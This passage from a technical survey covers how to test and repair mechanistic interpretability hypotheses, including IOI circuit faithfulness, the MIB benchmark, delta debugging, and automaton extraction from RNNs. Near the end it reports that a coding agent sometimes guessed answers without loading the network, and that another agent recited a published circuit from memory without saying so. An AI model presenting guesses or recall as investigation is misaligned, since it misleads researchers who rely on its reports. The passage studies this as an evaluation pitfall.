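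They scored each circuit by its average KL divergence from the network on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the network's answer under resample ablation (for greater-than, how often it gave a valid year). A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the lower KL divergence did worse on the second set. The table shows how often this happened when they compared an original circuit with an edited one.

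| Original circuit | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Greater-than | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Docstring | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Acronym (predicting an acronym's letter) | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Ten InterpBench circuits | 0–9.3% | 0–15.6% | 0–77.2% |

Under resample ablation, the score usually ranked edited circuits correctly, and most of its errors were small. Across all pairs of edited versions of the four published circuits, the median loss from a wrong ranking was one percentage point of agreement. Rankings under zero ablation could be much worse. For one InterpBench circuit, 71.7 per cent of the edits were misranked, with an average loss of 61 points.

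Part of this contrast comes from the design, because Geng and colleagues always measured final answers under resample ablation, which favours scores that use the same ablation. On the InterpBench circuits, some failures under zero ablation may come from the missing constants that Gupta and colleagues found. These percentages aren't mutation scores, because they include edits that left the agreement rate unchanged or improved it.

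Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by difference in probability, but changing the measure didn't solve the problem. For edited versions of the published circuits, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons across the three ablations.

They suspected that the replacement activations were disturbing the components inside the circuits, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson described. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits from automatic discovery methods and restored some of the network's true activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, restoring some set of activations corrected the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. The search tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the result shows that replacement activations can cause wrong rankings, but not that they cause nearly all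 of them.

### What MIB can and cannot score

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, mostly uses ordinary language models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a network stores a variable. Both parts use IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and the second adds a task about facts. Each input comes with fixed partner inputs for swapping activations. The private IOI test uses names and objects absent from the public examples, to discourage methods that merely fit the public data.

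For circuits, MIB reports the CPR and CMD scores described earlier. Without the true circuit, nobody knows the best CMD that a circuit of a given size could reach, or how many correct edges a method has missed. Mueller and colleagues therefore added one network with a planted IOI circuit. For this network they report AUROC, the chance that an edge inside the circuit receives a higher importance score than an edge outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5.

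| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small, IOI (lower is better) | AUROC on the planted IOI circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Ablating each edge separately gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at finding the planted edges. Information flow routes, a method that compares vectors without ablating anything, had a poor CMD but a good AUROC for finding the planted edges. The comparison is rough because the columns describe different networks and the slow edge-by-edge method used fewer examples. Still, a CMD close to zero is weak evidence that a method has found the edges the network uses.

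Researchers have mostly compared newer methods on CMD and CPR. In Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the best new entries reached a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but none has a reported score on the planted circuit. On another model's IOI prompts, one of them had a CMD of 0.57, almost as bad as the 0.72 for random scores.

The part on variables uses interchange interventions for most tasks and excludes examples where the model answers the base or source input incorrectly, so it can't show whether a proposed variable explains the model's mistakes.

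### Random circuits of the same size

Comparing a circuit with a random one of the same size tests whether a good score depends on which edges the circuit contains. One of *MechRL*'s checks requires such a random circuit to be unfaithful. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100.

Beating random circuits is an easy test to pass. If a random circuit keeps 1 per cent of the edges, any particular path of three edges has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving intact. A circuit can therefore beat every random circuit even if it misses an important head or includes many useless ones. Edited circuits like those of Geng and colleagues are harder to beat because they keep most of the original circuit.

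### Networks that have learned nothing

A method that claims to find what a network has learned should do much worse on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the features. A good description should let a language model pick out the tokens that activate the feature.

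In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Random networks can still preserve simple patterns in text, such as the presence of a particular word, and a feature that detects one word is easy to describe. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell to near chance. A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did distinguish trained networks from random ones. It was higher in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones.

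Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the method instead. They fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For making targeted edits to a model's knowledge, the partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

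They also planted 3,200 known features in artificial data. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The high scores of the partly random versions show that such scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. They don't prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real, because the partly random versions could still learn a good deal.

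Both studies concern features, not circuits. The closest result for a complete mechanism comes from Sutter and colleagues, who used flexible maps to match an IOI algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights.

### Checking that a test can detect anything

A test may also miss something that is there. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test of whether a direction in a model's activations lies within a group of directions related to morality. Known moral directions served as a positive control, a case the test should detect. At the token where one model decides whether to refuse a request, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set from random directions. Without this control, a low score for another direction could have been mistaken for evidence that it was unrelated to morality.

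The activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so directions are hard to tell apart. In another model, the threshold rose to 0.92 because one dimension accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, which made almost all random directions look alike. Rescaling the dimensions helped with the second problem but not the first. The examples come from one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure on only one or two of four models.

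A differential tester can make a positive control by altering the hypothesis in a way that should clearly matter, such as removing both the main and the backup name movers from the IOI circuit. If the test still passes, the tester needs to repair the generator and oracle before counting the original circuit's pass as evidence.

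## From a disagreement to a better hypothesis

A search can find hundreds of sentences on which the circuit and the network disagree. To use them, the tester has to shrink each failing sentence to the part that causes the disagreement, work out which failures share a cause, and repair the hypothesis by finding what it leaves out and adding it. Software engineers have automated the shrinking, and interpretability researchers have carried out the repair on the IOI circuit.

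### Shrinking a failing input

John Regehr recalls in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that random testing found so many compiler bugs that shrinking the failing programs became the bottleneck in reporting them. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) describe delta debugging, a general method for shrinking failing inputs that needs only such an input and an automatic check for the failure.

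1. Split the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one still fails, keep it and start again.
2. Otherwise, remove each part in turn and test the rest. If the rest still fails, keep that.
3. If nothing smaller fails, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single unit, such as one character, makes the failure disappear.

Removing two units at once might still give a smaller failing input, but finding the smallest one could mean testing every subset, and 20 units have about a million subsets. Zeller and Hildebrandt tried the method on an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser. After 57 tests, only the tag "SELECT" remained.

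Deletion can also turn a valid test into an invalid one. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that sets x to 2 and returns x + 1, for which one compiler gives the wrong number. Deleting the line that sets x leaves a shorter program on which the compilers still disagree, but only because x has no defined value. When Regehr and colleagues shrank 41 miscompiled programs without a strict check for undefined behaviour, 12 of the results were invalid.

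Their own tool, C-Reduce, runs such a check on every version. Besides deleting text, it can make changes such as replacing a + b with a, or removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it. It reduced the median program from 55,727 bytes to 192, while a widely used tool that only deletes lines stopped at 6,559.

Deleting words from a prompt causes the same trouble. For example, GPT-2 small wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney", while the IOI circuit completes it with "Sara". Deleting "Sara and" leaves only one name, which puts the prompt outside the claim's domain. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* applies delta debugging to a model's inputs while keeping its prediction fixed, but someone testing a circuit would do better to replace words than to delete them.

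Zeller and Hildebrandt's second algorithm isolates the difference between a failing input and a passing one. A tester can adapt it by copying words from the failing sentence into a passing sentence from the same template, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a snack to". The results below are invented.

| Words copied from the failing sentence | Do the circuit and the network disagree? |
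|---|---|
| Sara, Courtney | No |
| hospital, bone | No |
| Any one of the four words (four tests) | No |
| Courtney, hospital, bone | Yes |
| Courtney, bone | Yes |

After eight tests, the tester has a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word and give different test results. The circuit and the network disagree on "Then, Mary and Courtney went to the shop. Courtney gave a bone to" and agree when "snack" replaces "bone". The pair also shows that "bone" causes the disagreement only together with "Courtney", which the original sentence could not show.

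The check for failure has to be specific. Regehr and colleagues warn that a shrunken program may trigger a different bug from the original. For crashes, they avoid this by requiring the same error message, but a wrong result comes with no message to match. A circuit tester can require the same pair of outputs, in which the network predicts the repeated name and the circuit predicts the other one. If the check required only a high KL divergence, the search might end at a sentence for which the circuit predicts "them", a disagreement that probably has another cause.

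For longer prompts, *Extending Hierarchical Delta Debugging with Hoisting* describes a method that treats the input as a tree and prunes whole branches. On English text, it could remove a clause at a time and leave the remaining sentence grammatical.

### Many failures, one cause

Regehr and colleagues could sort compiler crashes by error message, but they found no obvious way to tell which miscompilations came from the same bug. They advise fixing whatever bug the reduced program exposes, then rerunning the original program. Someone testing a claimed mechanism can likewise rerun all the known failures after each repair to the mechanism and count how many disappear.

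Shrinking also helps group failures. Zeller and Hildebrandt point out that one simplified report can stand for several others that differ only in irrelevant details. If 50 failing sentences all shrink to a change of object, the tester probably has one problem to investigate instead of 50.

An ablated circuit allows a more direct test because the omitted components are still available. The tester restores the true output of an omitted head and checks whether this brings back the network's answer. The tester then groups the failures that are fixed by restoring the same head.

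As with deletions, testing one head at a time may not be enough, because two heads may reverse the circuit's answer only when both are restored. The compute needed to test every pair grows quickly, so a practical search needs a way to choose promising combinations.

### Repairing the indirect-object circuit

Zhang and colleagues ran such a search after finding that the published circuit reproduced few of GPT-2 small's mistakes. They considered all 144 attention heads at 25 kinds of position, such as the indirect object's name or the last word of the prompt. They excluded the 26 combinations already in the circuit, which left 3,574 possible single additions and about 6.4 million possible pairs.

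They looked for the extended circuit C with the highest value of

J(C) = A_err(C) − 8 × max(0, A_ok(C₀) − A_ok(C) − 0.005) − λ × P(C).

C₀ is the original circuit. For either C₀ or the extension, A_err is the rate of agreement with the network on prompts the network gets wrong, and A_ok is the rate on prompts it gets right. P is the average number of extra head outputs per prompt, and λ is the penalty for each one. Agreement on correct prompts can fall by half a percentage point without penalty, but each further point lost cancels eight points gained on errors. With λ at 0.0005, an extra output has to raise agreement on errors by 0.05 percentage points to offset its penalty. A second search used a λ four times as large.

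In each round, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to estimate which additions would help most. They then ran the circuit with each of the top four additions separately, with every pair of those four, and with larger groups of up to 16 additions. They kept the version with the highest J and also tried removing earlier additions. They then used a separate set of prompts to choose a small extension, with 63 additions, that kept at least 90 per cent of the best improvement.

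They froze this extension and ran it on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. Agreement on the errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the other prompts fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. The extension reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Two controls make it unlikely that the improvement came from adding heads indiscriminately or from pushing the circuit towards wrong answers:

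- Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3 and 41.3 per cent of the errors, with a median of 29.3.
- Adding a constant to the repeated name's logit in the original circuit reproduced 20.4 per cent, at the same agreement on correct prompts as the extension.

The random result is higher than one might expect because restoring arbitrary parts of a network brings the circuit closer to the full network. A repair therefore needs to be compared with a random one before anyone credits the particular heads it adds.

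Zhang and colleagues found the extension using mean ablation, but it also helped under resample ablation, raising agreement on errors from 40.9 to 60.9 per cent and on correct prompts from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent. It is less certain how much the extension lowers agreement on correct prompts under mean ablation. On another 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit set for the search.

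### What the missing heads were doing

To turn the 63 additions into an explanation, Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions changed the answer on the 137 recovered errors and found two routes.

On the main route, information about the object given changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second occurrence of the repeated name. These heads normally steer the name movers away from that name. The altered signal steers the name movers back towards it, so they copy the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the network on 120 of the 137 prompts. Most of these failures therefore share a cause, and the heads already in the circuit can produce the error when they receive the altered signal.

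The other route starts with five heads in the first layer, which alter the representation of the correct name. Later heads use that representation as a key when deciding where to attend. With the altered keys, the name movers retrieve the correct name less, and the negative name movers, which suppress whatever name they attend to, retrieve it more. Inserting the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 errors respond to either change.

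To test the object's influence, Zhang and colleagues ran the extended circuit on each original prompt but gave its added heads the information they would have read if the object had been "snack", keeping the attention weights the same. The extended circuit, which had been reproducing the network's error, now gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but 39 corrections did not depend on changes in their outputs.

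This bears on uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's earlier suspicion that components outside the circuit respond to kisses and necklaces. The swap is good evidence that omitted heads carry information about the object, and that this information can determine which name the network predicts. It doesn't show which property of the object matters, and "romantic" is only one candidate. The two sets of failures also differ in direction. In the recovered errors, the network predicts the repeated name and the original circuit doesn't. In the worst matched cases with kisses and necklaces, the circuit predicted the repeated name, and in the example given earlier the network was right. A natural next test is to run the extended circuit on those sentences and see whether the disagreements shrink.

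The written account also has to change, since it leaves out the object. A revised version might be that the object affects how strongly the S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name. That is still too vague to run as a program, because it doesn't specify which objects strengthen the suppression and which weaken it. More minimal pairs, with the same names and many different objects, could supply that information.

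### A loop that revises its own hypothesis

In the IOI study, people decided what to search for and interpreted the result. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) automated the whole cycle for a simpler kind of hypothesis. Their networks read a string one symbol at a time, update a vector called the state after each symbol, and accept or reject the string at the end. The hypothesis is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them on each symbol.

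The cycle uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and the researcher answers it by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if not, returns a string on which they differ.

Suppose a network reads strings of the letter a and accepts those whose length is a multiple of three. L* learns that the network accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "aa". No test so far separates "a" from "aa", so L* treats them as the same state and proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty string. The network also accepts "aaa", which is a counterexample. L* then separates "a" from "aa" by adding a test that appends one more a to each string.

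| String | Does the network accept it? | Does it accept the string plus one a? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No |
| a | No | No |
| aa | No | Yes |
| aaa | Yes | No |

The strings "a" and "aa" now have different rows, so they need separate states. The string "aaa" has the same row as the empty string, so it leads back to the start state. The new automaton has three states and is correct.

The equivalence query is the hard part because no one can run every string. Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately by building a second automaton from the network's internal states. They divide the space of state vectors into regions, treat each region as one state, and explore the two automata side by side. When the automata disagree about a string, the method checks it by running the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse,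 so the method splits one and continues. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, but the search can stop without finding one even when one exists.

They compared this with random sampling on networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Each method had 400 seconds per network.

| Network | Search | Deepest nesting the automaton handles | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
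|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Guided by internal states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Guided by internal states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random | 3 | 94.19% |

As in the earlier bracket example, random strings seldom reveal a failure on deeper nesting. On the GRU, a common type of recurrent network, random sampling found two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds. The guided search found ten, most of which led to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting. One of the ten was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

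An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had even plainer faults. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the guided search found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than the one supplied at the start.

The loop works because L* mechanically turns any counterexample into a new automaton. Nobody has an equivalent rule for circuits or written accounts. A failing sentence shows that the IOI account is wrong but not how to rewrite it, so researchers have begun to use language models for that step.

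### Agents that propose and test

HYVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues tested on 84 InterpBench circuits, records how a component behaves before proposing a role for it. If a test counts against the proposal, the agent tries again, taking the refuted idea into account, for up to three rounds.

With the best language model for each measure, HYVE correctly described the overall task for 83 per cent of the circuits and sorted components into five categories with 79 per cent accuracy. Its free-text descriptions of individual components did worse, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

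Validation was the weak point. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52 per cent of its code runs finished without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote weaker plans, but 93 per cent of its runs finished without an error. In one flawed plan, the agent had proposed that a component detects spam by combining features from earlier words. Its test could show that the component affected the output but not that it combined anything, so a hypothesis supported only by this kind of test has not really been tested.

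Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. It described the overall task correctly as often as HYVE did, about 77 per cent of the time, but ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network. The final answer alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent investigated the mechanism.

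HYVE did reasonably well in a trial on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini 3.1 Pro described only one. Gemini often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

Published circuits raise another difficulty, because an agent may recall the published explanation instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that analysed circuits from six earlier studies and often gave explanations close to the published ones. When Haklay and colleagues asked the model what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis.

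To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy changed little at moderate levels of noise and fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture. Memory alone can't explain the agent's success, since its accuracy would then have stayed high despite the noise. The results at moderate noise are ambiguous, because the agent could have been remembering the answer or still detecting the real pattern.

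The published answers can also be wrong. An earlier study called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent graded against that label would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

Differential testing could get around both problems, though neither team used it this way. The tester could give an agent some discrepancies, ask for a revised, executable hypothesis, and count how often the hypothesis disagrees with the network on inputs the agent has never seen. An agent that recited the original IOI account from memory would score badly on inputs where GPT-2 small makes errors.

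### When to stop

Each repair makes the hypothesis longer. The published IOI circuit has 26 heads at particular positions and the extended one has 89 such combinations, so the explanation more than tripled in size to recover 137 errors in 26,000 prompts. Further additions could presumably recover more, but a circuit containing every head would match the network exactly without explaining how it works.

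A written hypothesis can fail in the same way by collecting exceptions. "GPT-2 small gives the name that occurs once, except in these 884 sentences" would be right about every listed sentence but no better than before at predicting new errors. The tester should judge a repair on fresh inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did, and also rerun the sentences that used to pass, since 106 of them failed after Zhang and colleagues' repair.

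Length matters even when a repair works on fresh inputs. One method from statistics adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the list of cases it still gets wrong. In the earlier bracket example, the claim that the network accepts all well-nested strings has 6,954 exceptions at length 20. Adding the few words "up to depth four" removes all of these exceptions. A clause that mentions Courtney, the hospital and the bone takes about as many words as listing that one sentence, so it doesn't reduce the total. Zhang and colleagues' penalty λ makes a similar trade-off, but they chose its value, and a different value would have produced a circuit of a different size.

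A run of similar repairs may mean that the hypothesis has the wrong form. Weiss and colleagues' automata learned balanced brackets one level at a time, and each new level needs another state. No finite automaton can handle unlimited depth, so if the network could, the repairs would never end. A program with a counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one would replace the series of repairs with a single rule.

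Some networks may have no short description of the kind the researcher wants. On the email network, L* reached 134 states after 178 seconds, and its automaton agreed with the network on the training strings barely more often than chance. It ran out of time on the next revision. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. The counterexamples were still useful, because "25.net" had already shown that the network was not checking for a valid address.
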